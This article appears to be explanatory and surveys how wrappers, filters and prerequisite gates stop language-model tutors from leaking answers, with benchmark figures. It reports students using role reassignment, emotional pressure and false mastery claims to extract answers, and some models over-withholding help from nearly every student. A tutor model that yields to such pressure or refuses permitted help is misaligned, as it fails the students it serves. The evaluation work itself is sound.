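# Output filters and prior-knowledge modules in language-model tutors

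## Why a tutor withholds answers, and where the controls sit

A language-model tutor is a chat program that uses a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, to help students with exercises. The model can usually solve the exercise itself, and a student who copies its answer may finish the homework without learning the method. Designers therefore put software, called a wrapper, around the tutor model, which is the language model that writes the replies. The wrapper limits the replies without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A wrapper can contain an output filter, a prior module, or both. An output filter checks a finished draft and then releases, rewrites or replaces it. A prior module holds knowledge or rules fixed before the model writes, such as a worked solution or a limit on how much help a student may get.

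### The assistance dilemma

An exercise is meant to improve what the student can do afterwards, and people retain much less of what they read passively than of what they work out themselves. A tutor that supplies every step therefore removes the work that students learn from. Too little help also fails, because a student who is stuck practises nothing. Learning scientists call this trade-off the assistance dilemma. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) argues that much of the effect of good one-to-one tutoring comes from withholding the answer long enough for the student to construct it. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) cites a randomized classroom study in which students with an unguarded chatbot did better during practice but worse on a later test without it.

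How much a tutor should withhold is still an open question. Beginners often do well with a fully worked example, which withholds nothing, and the right amount changes as the student improves. Teachers call help that adjusts this way scaffolding. It lets a student do a task slightly too hard to do alone, and the teacher removes it as the student's skill grows. Three psychologists introduced the metaphor in 1976 to describe how adults helped small children build a pyramid out of wooden blocks, with the children doing most of the building.

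A hint is a small piece of scaffolding that helps the student progress without completing the step for them. Tutoring programs usually arrange hints in a hint ladder, an ordered list of kinds of help that runs from encouragement to the full solution, and offer a more specific hint each time the student asks again.

### Two coats

*AutoTutor meets Large Language Models* (Pal Chowdhury, Zouhar and Sachan, 2024) uses a word problem that shows how hard it can be to tell a hint from an answer. Mikhael buys two old coats, one for $200 and one for $250, cleans and mends them, and sells each at a 20% profit. How much does he make?

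A student can reach the answer in two ways. One is to add the prices to get 450 and take 20% of that, which is 90. The other is to take 20% of each coat's price, which gives 40 for the first and 50 for the second, and add them to get 90. Here are three replies a tutor might send to a student who has not started.

| Reply | What the student still has to do |
|---|---|
| "How much did he spend on the coats altogether?" | Add the prices, then see what to do with the total and do it |
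| "He spent $450 altogether. What is 20% of that?" | One multiplication |
| "He made $90." | Nothing |

The top reply is a hint, though it still nudges the student towards the first route. The middle reply leaks a step and the bottom one leaks the answer. A leak is a reply that discloses the answer, or a decisive step, when the tutor was meant to withhold it. Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, also counts a reply that narrows the search so far that the student no longer constructs the key step, such as "Add the two prices and take a fifth of the total." That reply contains none of the numbers in the solution, so a program that searched replies for 450 and 90 would miss it. The program would also miss "the first coat earned him $40" unless its reference solution, the correct worked solution used for comparison, covered both routes.

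### From written hints to general models

Older tutoring systems had little trouble with leaks because people decided in advance what the program could tell a student. *Towards an Intelligent Tutor for Mathematical Proofs* (Autexier, Dietrich and Schiller, 2012) describes three designs. Model-tracing tutors use rules that imitate a student's reasoning, including typical mistakes, to compute a series of hints that gradually reveal the next step. Constraint-based tutors check the student's work against conditions that every correct solution meets, and show a prepared message for each condition it fails. Example-tracing tutors compare each step with a solution graph, a map of the possible steps on which the tutor's designers can also mark common errors. For the coats, such a graph would have one branch through 450 and another through 40 and 50.

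These systems gave the full answer only where their design allowed it, usually at the end of a sequence of hints. Students discovered this, and some clicked through the hints to reach the answer. The main drawback was the labor needed to build the systems. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues cite an estimate that one hour of interaction with a student took over 100 hours of expert time, and mention an early tutor for the programming language LISP that needed 475 rules to cover common errors.

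A general language model removes most of that labor, but it also removes the boundary, because no one has listed what the model may write. Macina and colleagues give two reasons why models answer by default. The text that models learn from contains many questions followed directly by answers, and later training rewards replies that seem immediately helpful. A question that only helps four turns later scores badly under that kind of training.

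The pattern shows up in ordinary use. Lee and Park (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, sorted 14,637 model replies to 203 students in a university AI course on a five-level scale of directness. More than 95% fell under Explaining or Solving, the high-help levels. After the researchers accounted for earlier achievement and behavior in the dialogue, the level of help added little to predictions of the students' results on three later exams. This is weak evidence that direct help does no harm, because too few replies withheld help to allow much comparison.

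### Four places to put a control

The earliest and easiest control to apply is the prompt, the instructions sent to the model with the student's message. OpenAI built study mode, ChatGPT's tutoring setting, on instructions it wrote with teachers and other specialists. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode*, the company chose this approach because it could change the instructions quickly, and accepted "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations" as a result. The model may not follow its prompt, however. Pisan reports that even a capable model does not reliably withhold answers with a prompt alone when a frustrated student keeps pressing.

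A prior module also acts before the model writes, but its decision does not depend on whether the model follows instructions. For the coat problem, it might store both routes, record that the student has reached 450, and tell the model to ask only what 20% of the total is. Even when the module decides correctly, the model may still work out the 90 itself and leak it in the reply.

The software can also constrain the reply while the model is producing it. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) describes the simplest method, masking, in which the software sets the probability of any token that would break the rule to zero just before the model picks one. But masking checks only the next token. If the answer is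 90 and the software bans "90" after the model has written "He made $", some other number has to follow, and it will be wrong. The model could also spell the answer out in letters.

A better method treats the rule as a condition on the whole reply. McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, write it as

π(x) = p(x) φ(x) / Z

where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to a reply x, φ(x) is 1 if the reply obeys the rule and 0 if it does not, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Say a model would write "He made $90" with probability 0.9 and ask about the total cost with probability 0.1. If the rule forbids the first reply and allows the second, Z is 0.1 and the question gets all the probability. Nobody can compute Z over every possible reply, so the software approximates. It keeps several partial replies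 going at once, scores them as they grow, and from time to time drops weak ones and copies promising ones.

McCurdy and colleagues used this method to make small models practise particular grammar with learners of English, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb in -ing. A model with half a billion parameters produced the target grammar 58% of the time with one candidate reply and 98% with eight, slightly above the best earlier result, which came from a model 140 times larger. Generating more candidates takes longer. With 32, a model with eight billion parameters slowed to 60 words a minute, below the 70 to 90 at which second-language learners read. The replies can also get worse. In *Grammar Control in Dialogue Response Generation for Language Learning Chatbots* (2025), which uses a related method, ratings fell steadily as the grammar rule got more weight.

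These experiments show that constraints can make a reply include something. Keeping an answer out looks harder, because a short program can recognize "enjoy swimming", but it would be hard to write one that lists every way of revealing that the answer is 90.

The remaining control, the output filter, acts when the draft is complete. It can check the reply as a whole, compare it with the reference solution, or pass it to a judge model, a language model that checks whether a reply breaks a rule. If the draft fails, the student gets a rewritten version or a prepared fallback reply. The student has to wait for these steps to finish. Macina and colleagues instead train the tutor model to withhold answers, which changes the model's weights and so falls outside the wrapper.

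In "prior module", "prior" means fixed in advance. In statistics, a prior is a probability held before taking some evidence into account, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. Work on constrained generation uses the statistical sense, with the language model itself as the prior. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) treats the model's probability for a text as the prior and combines it with a score for the desired property. In the formula above, p is the prior and π is the posterior, while a solution graph or a limit on help is closer to φ, the rule. The mastery estimate, a record or statistical estimate of which skills a student already has, is a prior in both senses when it is a probability that the program updates after each attempt.

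### Counting leaks and lost help

The obvious measure of a control is its leak rate, the share of replies or conversations that contain a leak. The rate per conversation can be much higher than the rate per reply. If 3% of replies leak, each independently of the others, about 26% of ten-reply conversations contain at least one leak. In practice, leaks probably cluster in conversations where a student pushes for the answer, which would lower the 26% figure.

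A low leak rate is easy to get because a guard that blocks everything stops all forbidden outputs. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point this out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, and add that a guard can preserve all permitted outputs by passing everything. They prove that no program can do both perfectly when a model can produce any text and no algorithm can decide which texts break the policy. The proof does not establish how often a working filter errs. For rules about meaning or effect, they recommend stating a tolerable error rate for a given kind of use and adversary, which is also practical advice for tutors.

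So a leak rate should be reported with a measure of over-blocking, which is stopping or weakening a reply that was legitimate help. Two more measures help show the controls' drawbacks. Rated helpfulness is the score that people or a judge model give to the replies students would see, including fallbacks. Delay is the extra time students wait.

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 draft replies leak the answer, and that a filter catches 90% of leaks and wrongly stops 5% of the other replies. It stops 27 leaks and misses 3, reducing the leak rate from 3% to 0.3%. It also stops about 48 of the 970 good replies, so nearly two thirds of the replies it stops are legitimate help, despite its seemingly low error rates. For half of its stops to be correct, it would have to wrongly stop only about 2.8% of good replies.

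This happens because leaks are rare. A small error rate on the many good replies produces more stops than a high success rate on the few bad ones. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of language models that check citations, gives a more extreme case. When 2% of entries are bad, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms. The effect also makes results from adversarial tests hard to apply to a classroom. If half the drafts in a test of 1,000 leak, the filter described above stops 450 leaks and 25 good replies, so 95% of its stops are correct.

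Whether stopping 27 leaks is worth losing 48 replies depends a lot on what the student gets instead. A decent general hint may keep the loss small, but a bare refusal leaves a student who needed help still stuck.

### The same sentence for different students

Filters for harmful content face the same trade-off and are tested in a similar way. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), for instance, evaluates a guard by how many harmful requests still get an answer and how many harmless ones get a refusal. Each request in the test sets is labeled harmful or harmless regardless of who sends it.

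Labels like that do not work for a tutor. "He spent $450 altogether" is a leak to a student who has not started, useful confirmation for one who has just added the prices and wants to check the sum, and a line of working in a worked solution that the teacher has approved. According to Kadir, tutoring differs from content moderation because what the tutor must protect varies from problem to problem, and permission to reveal it depends on the student and can change during a conversation. In *SHAPE* (2026), a framework for testing educational models, that permission depends on what the student knows, and a tutor should ask guiding questions when the student lacks concepts that the problem requires. A student who is still learning percentages and one who mastered them last year could ask the same question about the coats and need different replies.

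A tutoring filter therefore needs more than the text of the reply it is checking. In the hint ladder that Pal Chowdhury and colleagues sketch for the coat problem, the tutor first asks for the total cost, then tells the student to add 200 and 250, and finally gives the answer, 450. A filter with no record of the student's two failed attempts would block that last reply and log it as a leak.

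## MWPTutor: a fixed teaching script with a check on every reply

MWPTutor, which Pal Chowdhury and colleagues built in 2024 to teach math word problems, keeps a running record of which solution step the student is on and how much help the student has already had with it. A filter for the coat problem would need this kind of record. A script fixes what kind of reply comes next, and the language model only supplies the wording. MWPTutor is therefore an early, clear example of a strong prior module. It also has a small output filter that checks the model's hints and answers.

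### AutoTutor's moves

The script comes from AutoTutor, a program that taught computer literacy to college students around 2000 through typed conversation. Person, Graesser and colleagues describe in *Dialog Move Generation and Conversation Management in AutoTutor* how the designers studied thousands of pages of transcripts from untrained human tutors and copied the moves they found. A pump asks for more ("What else?"). A hint points towards a missing idea. A prompt, which is unrelated to the prompts people send to language models, asks for one specific piece of information, often as a blank to fill in. An elaboration states the idea outright. One version of AutoTutor repeated hint, prompt and elaboration until the student, and not just the tutor, had put the idea into words.

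People wrote all of this material by hand. The script had 36 topics, each with a main question and about five points that a good answer should include. Each point needed its own hints, prompts and elaborations, and the writers also added corrections for the wrong answers they expected. The replies still sometimes fitted badly. In one early session, a student typed "i don't know" because the question was confusing, and AutoTutor supplied the missing words. The designers then added 78 conversational pathways for different types of student message. According to Person and colleagues, these cleared up most of the confusion about whose turn it was, but AutoTutor still had to choose its replies from a fixed set.

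MWPTutor keeps the moves, calls the elaboration an assertion, and leaves the writing to GPT-4.

### The coat problem as a machine

A finite-state transducer is a machine that is always in one of a fixed list of states, and its current state is its only memory. When it takes an input, it follows fixed rules to move to another state and produce an output. A turnstile, for example, is either locked or unlocked. A valid ticket unlocks it and turns a light green, and a person walking through locks it again.

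Each state in MWPTutor combines a solution step with a teaching move. The coat problem has five steps across two routes: 450 then 90 on one, and 40, 50 then 90 on the other. Each step can be at the hint, prompt or assertion, which makes 15 states. The pump adds a few more because it comes before the student has chosen a step.

The software generates the steps automatically from the problem and its final answer. It asks the model for several solutions with one calculation per step, throws out any with an arithmetic error or a wrong final answer, and merges the rest into a tree. Students come to MWPTutor with a failed attempt, so the software compares that attempt with the tree line by line and starts tutoring at the first line that matches no step.

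Here is what the tutor can send at the step 200 + 250 = 450.

| Move | Reply | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Pump | "What should be the next step?" | None, because the text is fixed |
| Hint | "Can you calculate the total cost incurred?" | Must not contain 450, or a word for an operation such as "add" |
| Prompt | "You have to add 200 and 250." | Must not contain 450 |
| Assertion | "The answer is 450." | Must contain 450 |

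The tutor opens with the pump. If the student answers 450, the software confirms it and pumps for the next step, which is now 20% of 450. If the student answers 40, the software moves to the other branch. If the student names a valid step without working it out, the tutor asks for the calculation. Any other answer leads to the hint, and further failures lead to the prompt and then the assertion, after which the student only has to repeat 450. A correct answer at any point moves the student to the next step.

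This limits the length of a conversation. If the student will repeat an answer once the tutor has given it, a solution with S steps takes at most 2 + 4S exchanges, or 2 + 6S in a version that allows three prompts per step. For the route through 450, that is 10 or 14 exchanges. A student who fails on purpose, much like those who clicked through the hints in older systems, gets each result after the same number of failures as one who is really stuck. The script counts failures on the current problem and has no mastery estimate to tell the two apart.

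### What the check catches

When a draft fails its check, the software asks the model for new drafts until one passes. This works because a language model picks its words partly at random, so a second attempt is usually different. The check is needed because the instructions for a hint include the step's result, and the model might reveal it despite being told not to.

Searching a reply for a number works better with the script than without it, because the script narrows what the tutor must withhold to a single number. But the rule covers only the current step, so a hint about the total cost would pass even if it mentioned the final profit of $90.

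The rule about operations also failed at least once. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues print a hint about book sales that tells the student to "subtract" two years' sales from the total. "Subtract" is on the list of forbidden words, and all three people who rated the hint said it gave the step away. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues do not explain how the hint got past the check.

The check also does not screen for false statements. In a problem about the monthly cost of keeping a dog, where medicine costs $100, one prompt described that cost as a two-digit number. Two of the three raters still marked the prompt as helpful.

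### Writing replies in advance or live

Pal Chowdhury and colleagues built two versions of MWPTutor. In the cached version, the model writes every hint, prompt and assertion before any student uses the tutor. The software then has the model answer its own hint, and keeps the hint only if the answer matches the result of the step. Teachers can read and correct the stored replies. Because the model writes nothing during tutoring, the tutor can run without an internet connection and cannot make new errors in front of a student.

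The live version writes hints and prompts during the conversation, using the last four messages and the steps the student has already solved. It sounds more natural, but its errors can reach students without anyone reading them first.

People who worked in education rated 289 hints and prompts from the two versions. They judged almost a third of the 102 cached hints redundant, usually because the student had just proposed the step that the hint was about. They judged 12 of the 88 live hints redundant. The live version did slightly worse on prompts, with 5 of 70 rated unhelpful, compared with none of 29 for the cached version. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that this may be because the live version can give several prompts for one step, so each adds less.

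The cached version also leaked an answer in a way that no check on the model's writing could have stopped. The correct answer to a step about chicken feed was 60 cups, but the student wrote 60 only as an intermediate figure on the way to a wrong answer of 180. The software found the 60 and sent its stock message saying that 60 was correct, which told the student the answer. The live version accepts an answer only if the number matches and the model also judges it correct. It sometimes made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct answers and asking students to repeat or revise them.

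### The test against GPT-4

The test compared MWPTutor with GPT-4 prompted to act as a tutor. The prompt included the correct final answer and described a tutor who dislikes giving direct answers. Another language model played the student. It started from a wrong solution and had instructions not to change its mind without good reason.

On 180 easy problems from MultiArith, every version succeeded at least 98% of the time and almost never told the student the answer. The versions differed on 45 harder problems from MathDial, a collection of tutoring conversations. The tutoring score in the table is the harmonic mean of the share of conversations in which the student reached the answer and the share in which the student reached it without being told. This kind of average is low if either share is low.

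| Tutor | Student reached the answer | Tutor told the final answer | Tutoring score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with instructions only | 82% | 0% | 0.82 |
| MWPTutor, live, GPT-4 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| MWPTutor, cached, GPT-4 | 96% | 11% | 0.90 |
| MWPTutor, cached, MetaMath-13B | 91% | 33% | 0.71 |

GPT-4 with instructions alone already had a leak rate of zero, so the script could not reduce leaks here. Instead, it helped stop the tutor from accepting wrong answers. GPT-4 failed to get the student to the answer in eight conversations, and in all eight it accepted a wrong answer as correct, even though its instructions contained the right one. MWPTutor does not move on until the right number appears. This check is not quite foolproof, since the cached version accepted −40 when the answer was 40, but GPT-4 did the same.

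The test used a GPT-4 version from late 2023 and MetaMath-13B, a small open model trained for math. A tutor model from late 2026 would probably accept far fewer wrong answers when given the correct one, so I don't expect the gap between 82% and 100% to hold today.

The measure counts only the final answer, so a tutor could state the 450, leave the student to take 20% of it, and still score zero. A simulated student also doesn't get bored or annoyed by redundant questions. After reading all 45 conversations, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues decided not to try either system on real students until they had improved it a lot.

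A follow-up study, *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), compared the live version with human tutors. It showed 210 pairs of conversations to 35 people with teaching experience, without telling them that a machine was involved. The raters preferred MWPTutor on empathy, scaffolding and conciseness, and its lead on engagement was not statistically significant. But they saw only the first five turns, and MWPTutor's full conversations were usually longer, so the conciseness result means little. A smaller comparison using GPT-4o without the script showed similar trends, which suggests that the raters liked the model's manner more than the script's structure. The script was meant to ensure accuracy, and GPT-4o without it had problems in 6 of 30 conversations, including one where it gave a wrong answer.

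### StratL: scripting the purpose of a reply

MWPTutor's script requires problems that break down into calculations. Puech, Macina and colleagues (2024) built StratL on GPT-4o in *Towards the Pedagogical Steering of Large Language Models for Tutoring*. StratL fixes only the purpose of each reply, which they call an intent, such as "give a hint" or "ask for intuition".

Each turn has three stages. First, one call to the model labels the student's last message, for example as containing a numerical error, asking how to solve the problem, or suggesting a lack of confidence. A transition graph drawn up by learning scientists then uses fixed rules to select the next intents from these labels and the previous intents. Finally, the software adds a short sentence for each intent to the tutor model's instructions. Nothing checks the finished reply, so StratL is a prior module without an output filter.

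The graph follows productive failure, in which students explore an open-ended problem before anyone teaches them how to solve it. If a student makes a mistake, the tutor asks them to find it, and gives a strong hint only if the mistake persists. If a student asks for help, the tutor asks them for a guess. This is meant to get students to try several approaches, even unsuccessful ones.

Puech and colleagues tried StratL with 17 ninth-graders in Singapore. Each student spent 15 minutes on one of two problems, with either StratL or the same model under general tutoring instructions. One problem was to invent a measure of how consistently a soccer player scores. On it, students with StratL came up with 2.6 different approaches on average, while the ordinary tutor did not draw out more than one. Students with StratL also found more of the key ideas by themselves (p = 0.046), but they rated the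 tutor's helpfulness at 1.2 out of 3, against 2.0 for the ordinary tutor. Each group had only four or five students, so all of these numbers are uncertain. The trial did not measure learning.

The graph also depends on the labels. In a separate check, 82% of the labels the model assigned were right, and it assigned 75% of those it should have. One student complained, "The AI keeps on asking me to check my answer although it was correct." A wrong label in MWPTutor often leads to one redundant question, while in StratL it can lead to intents that contradict each other.

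### SocraticRepair: a plan without a fixed order

*SocraticRepair* (Kopytskyi, Seyedebrahimi and Yang, 2026) uses a looser script to help students fix bugs in Python programs. Before the conversation, a model that has seen the correct code writes a plan with three to eight objectives, some about the code and some about what the student has misunderstood. The student can meet them in any order, which suits a program with several bugs. Whenever the student proposes new code, the software runs it against tests. The session ends only when the code passes and the student has also shown the understanding described in the plan.

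Kopytskyi and colleagues trained the tutor model, a small open model with seven billion parameters, on simulated tutoring conversations. They compared it with GPT-4o by testing each model in 159 conversations, again with simulated students.

| | SocraticRepair | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a leak | 1.9% | 7.4% |
| Conversations with a leak | 12.6% | 33.3% |
| Average exchanges per conversation | 8.0 | 5.0 |

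The leak rate fell by a factor of four per reply but only 2.6 per conversation, because SocraticRepair's conversations were longer. Leaks hardly clustered within conversations. If they had been independent, about 14% of SocraticRepair's conversations would have contained at least one. Leaks may have clustered so little because the simulated students could be set to be confused, wrong or off topic, but not to demand the answer.

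A judge model scored the quality of the tutors' replies. SocraticRepair scored higher on the quality of its questions and on leaving the reasoning to the student. GPT-4o scored higher on accuracy and on responding to what the student had just said. Because SocraticRepair had both a plan and special training, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to the plan.

When the small model wrote its own plans, 41 of 52 contained technical errors, so Kopytskyi and colleagues ran the comparison with plans that GPT-4o had written and another model had verified. An error in a plan is worse than an error in a single reply, because the tutor uses the plan to guide the student through the whole conversation. MWPTutor can check its solutions by redoing the arithmetic, but there is no equally simple way to check a plan written in plain English.

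### When the student takes another route

A third way to solve the coat problem is to add the selling prices, $240 and $300, to get $540, then subtract the $450 the coats cost, which leaves $90. If a student starts with "he sells them for 240 and 300", neither number is on the tree. The cached version would find no match and answer with a hint about a step on one of its own routes. The live version relies on the model's judgment, but its instructions for prompts are to tell a student who goes in a different direction "that it is not what we want", so the student would hear that a correct start was wrong, or at least unwelcome.

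Asking the model for more solutions would make this less common, but the tree would grow quickly, since five calculations that a student can do in any order need 120 separate paths. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues propose a richer graph in which paths can rejoin. SocraticRepair avoids the problem of order by keeping a set of objectives, though a student whose approach makes one objective unnecessary could still get stuck on it. StratL has a separate label for a complete solution that differs from the reference solution. The tutor then asks about the limits of the student's method to encourage another attempt.

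A script can also avoid the problem by asking questions that have no correct answer. *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection* (2026) describes a finite-state script that takes students through questions about their goals and plans for a robotics project. The language model only checks whether an open answer is relevant and, if it is not, prompts the student for more detail.

Tutors without a script do this too, so scripts are not the only cause. In the Singapore trial, the student who complained that "The AI only listens to key points that it wants" was using the ordinary tutor. In *MUSE*, Cen and Sonkar (2026) measured the same behavior in four open models on 150 programming problems, each with three valid solutions. The simulated student proposed a valid approach that differed from any the tutor had suggested at the start. The tutors supported that approach, or gave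 advice that fitted any approach, in only 28% to 59% of conversations.

A scripted tutor that steers students back to its own solution route may therefore be no worse than the free-form tutor it replaces, but none of these studies compares the two directly on routes that the script leaves out. The script makes the tutor's behavior more predictable, which helps a teacher who wants to add a missing route, though the first student to take that route will not benefit.

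In Cen and Sonkar's experiments, three of the four models became more supportive of students whose reasoning was sound when the tutor began by asking what the student had tried. Training one of the models on examples of responsive tutoring also helped, raising its support to about 60%. The trained model did about equally well whether or not its instructions listed the three solutions, so listing the solutions does not by itself make a model follow the student's approach.

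## SHAPE: a map of prerequisites decides whether an answer may be given

MWPTutor's script counts a student's failures but doesn't record what the student knew beforehand. *SHAPE*, which Sihang Zhao, Kangrui Yu and colleagues published in April 2026, combines a benchmark for tutors with a prior-knowledge module that allows a full answer only if the student has already mastered every concept the question requires.

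### The map and the gate

The module relies on a map of prerequisites. Each node is a concept, and an arrow from fractions to percentages means a student must master fractions before percentages. The arrows never form a loop. A student's state is the set of concepts they have mastered.

A small map for the coat problem might have five concepts. Arrows run from addition to multiplication, then to fractions, then to percentages, and another arrow runs from addition to profit. The solution directly uses only percentages and profit, but the required set also includes every concept that leads to them, so it contains all five.

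Write Req(q) for the concepts that a question q requires, and s for the student's state. The gate is

g(q, s) = 1 if s contains every concept in Req(q), and 0 otherwise.

If g is 1, the tutor may give the answer. If g is 0, the tutor should ask about something the student is missing and include a concept from the teaching frontier. The frontier consists of the missing concepts whose immediate prerequisites the student has mastered.

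| Concepts mastered | Concepts missing | g | Teaching frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, multiplication | Fractions, percentages, profit | 0 | Fractions, profit |
| Addition, multiplication, fractions, profit | Percentages | 0 | Percentages |
| All five | None | 1 | Empty |

A student who knows only addition and multiplication isn't ready for percentages, because fractions come first. A suitable question for this student would be "What is a fifth of 200?" rather than "What is 20% of 200?" A reply also fails the definition if it introduces a concept outside the required set, such as compound interest, or teaches something the student has already mastered.

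These ideas are older than language models. In *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, Doignon and Falmagne (2015) review a theory they first published in 1985, which also treats a student's knowledge as a set. Only sets that respect the prerequisites are possible, so the map above allows 9 of the 32 sets of concepts. The frontier corresponds to the theory's "outer fringe", which *PsycAssist* (de Chiusole, Spinoso and colleagues, 2024) describes as what a person is ready to learn.

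ALEKS, a tutoring program that millions of students have used, has long put this theory into practice. Its map of beginning algebra can have 650 types of problem and many millions of possible states, but 25 to 35 questions are enough to find a student's state. In elementary school math, students who chose a topic from their outer fringe had a median estimated success rate of 93%, based on 1.9 million attempts to learn a topic. Falmagne co-founded the company behind ALEKS, so this isn't independent evidence, but it suggests that a good map can predict what a student can learn next. Building a good map takes a lot of work, and the ALEKS developers used large amounts of student data to do it.

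### From a question to a reply

The gate works in three stages. First, the language model breaks the student's question into one to six solution steps and matches each step to a concept from a fixed list. Then an ordinary script removes the concepts the student has mastered. If none remain, an answering agent writes a short worked solution. Otherwise, a tutoring agent asks about the remaining concepts, one small question at a time. Both agents are language models with different instructions.

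The script checks only the concepts that the solution uses directly, without following the arrows back to their prerequisites. This gives the same result as the full gate as long as the student's state is consistent with the map, since a student who has mastered percentages must also have mastered fractions. A plain list of concepts would therefore be enough to decide whether to give the answer, though the arrows still matter for choosing what to teach.

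### The benchmark

Zhao and colleagues drew up a map of 211 linear algebra concepts, using the topic titles of an online course. They then chose 1,786 problems of medium difficulty, meaning that a small open model solved each one between 20% and 80% of the time. Two language models listed the concepts that each problem uses directly, and people settled the disagreements. The researchers paired each problem with every possible combination of mastered and missing concepts, then dropped combinations that violated the map's prerequisites, leaving 9,087 student-question pairs. The main experiments used a random sample of 200.

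The benchmark has three measures:

- Safety is the share of replies that withhold the answer when the gate is closed (g = 0). The leak rate per reply, for these students, is 100% minus safety.
- Helpfulness is the share of replies that attempt a solution when the gate is open (g = 1). A low score means over-blocking.
- Pedagogy is the share of safe replies that ask about a concept the student is missing.

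GPT-5 graded the replies, with some manual checking. The helpfulness score includes wrong solutions as well as correct ones. Under pressure from the student, for example, Qwen3-80B with the gate scored 100% on helpfulness, but only 60% to 66% of its solutions were correct.

The simulated students are also unusually well prepared, since they already know the foundations and differ only in which of the one to four concepts used directly in the solution they know. The benchmark would never include the student in the top row of the table, who doesn't know fractions. It is therefore a good test of whether a tutor withholds answers from the right students, but a weak test of whether the tutor can work back through several layers of missing prerequisites.

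### What the gate changed

The comparison tutor had the same tutoring instructions but no separate gate. These instructions listed what the student knew and didn't know, and told the tutor to give direct answers only to students with no gaps. The experiment therefore compares leaving the model to apply this rule with having a script apply it.

Each safety figure in the table is the lower of two results, one under pressure that forbids the tutor to refuse or ask questions and one under pressure that assigns it a different role.

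| Model | Safety with instructions only | Safety with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B | 0% | 92.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.23% | 92.25% |
| GPT-5 | 74.35% | 85.92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.41% | 39.44% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 1.41% |

The gate greatly helped most of the larger models but did almost nothing for Qwen3-8B. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the small model could not follow the tutoring agent's instructions well enough. These models all date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the exact scores are out of date. But stronger models may not be better at withholding answers on their own. Without the gate, Claude Opus 4.5 gave away answers far more often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 66% on safety.

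Results without any pressure show why safety can't stand alone.

| Model | Safety, instructions only | Helpfulness, instructions only | Safety, gate | Helpfulness, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B | 99.29% | 1.12% | 90.85% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 17.88% | 93.66% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.86% | 38.55% | 93.66% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.82% | 99.44% | 91.55% | 100% |
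| GPT-5 | 91.21% | 100% | 89.44% | 100% |

Qwen3-80B barely distinguished between students who were allowed to have the answer and students who weren't. With instructions alone, it withheld the answer from nearly everyone, which made it look almost perfectly safe. Under pressure, it answered everyone. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 had milder forms of the same problem. The gate fixed it for all three models but allowed a few more leaks.

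Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 already applied the rule well when students cooperated, and adding the gate made them slightly worse. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of closed-gate replies that both withheld the answer and asked about a missing concept fell from 74% to 67%. The gate helps much more when students push for answers. When students used role play, it raised that share from 11% to 76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The pedagogy score fell slightly in that comparison because it covers only safe replies, and the gate produced many more of them.

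The gate adds little computation. An exchange with it used about 1,135 tokens on average, compared with 943 for the ordinary tutor. The student also has to wait for the model to analyze the question before it starts replying.

### Why a closed gate can still leak

Closing the gate only changes the model's instructions. In these experiments, every agent received the student's whole message, including any attempt to extract the answer. Zhao and colleagues left those attempts in to measure the effect of the gate by itself, because removing them might also have improved the results. Nothing checks the finished reply, so when the tutoring agent doesn't follow its instructions, the student gets the answer.

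The gate can also open by mistake. The model that lists the required concepts reads the same message, and if it leaves percentages off the list for the coat problem, a student whose only gap is percentages will get the full solution. Even without pressure, the gated tutors leaked in 6% to 23% of closed-gate cases. The scores don't distinguish leaks caused by wrong lists from leaks caused by tutoring agents that didn't follow their instructions.

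The gate's effect varied under other kinds of pressure. Without the gate, limits on the form of the reply reduced Claude Opus 4.5's safety to 6%, well below its "worst case" in the main test. The gate raised it to 94%. Emotional pressure reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety to 39% without the gate, and it was 38% with the gate.

A stricter design could give the tutoring agent only the math problem and the list of missing concepts. This would keep most manipulation from reaching the agent, but it would also miss useful messages such as "I got 450 and don't know what to do next." With an output filter, the agent could still see those messages, because the filter would check the reply instead.

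When simulated students falsely claimed to have mastered the prerequisites, safety for Gemini 2.5 Flash without the gate fell from 94% to 74%, while Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed. A gate that reads the student's state from a stored record shouldn't open because of such a claim, but it needs a source for that record.

### Estimating mastery from answers

The benchmark supplies each student's state, but a real tutor has to estimate it, usually from right and wrong answers. The standard method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, comes from *Knowledge tracing* (Corbett and Anderson, 1994). It assumes that a student either has or hasn't mastered a skill, and updates the probability of mastery, P(L), after each answer.

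The method allows for lucky guesses and careless mistakes. G is the probability that a student without the skill answers correctly, and S is the probability that a student with the skill slips and answers wrongly. After a correct answer, Bayes' rule gives

P(L | correct) = P(L)(1 − S) / [P(L)(1 − S) + (1 − P(L))G]

and after a wrong one

P(L | wrong) = P(L)S / [P(L)S + (1 − P(L))(1 − G)].

The student may also have learned something from the attempt. If T is the probability of picking up the skill in one attempt, the new estimate is

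P(L) for the next question = P(L | answer) + (1 − P(L | answer))T.

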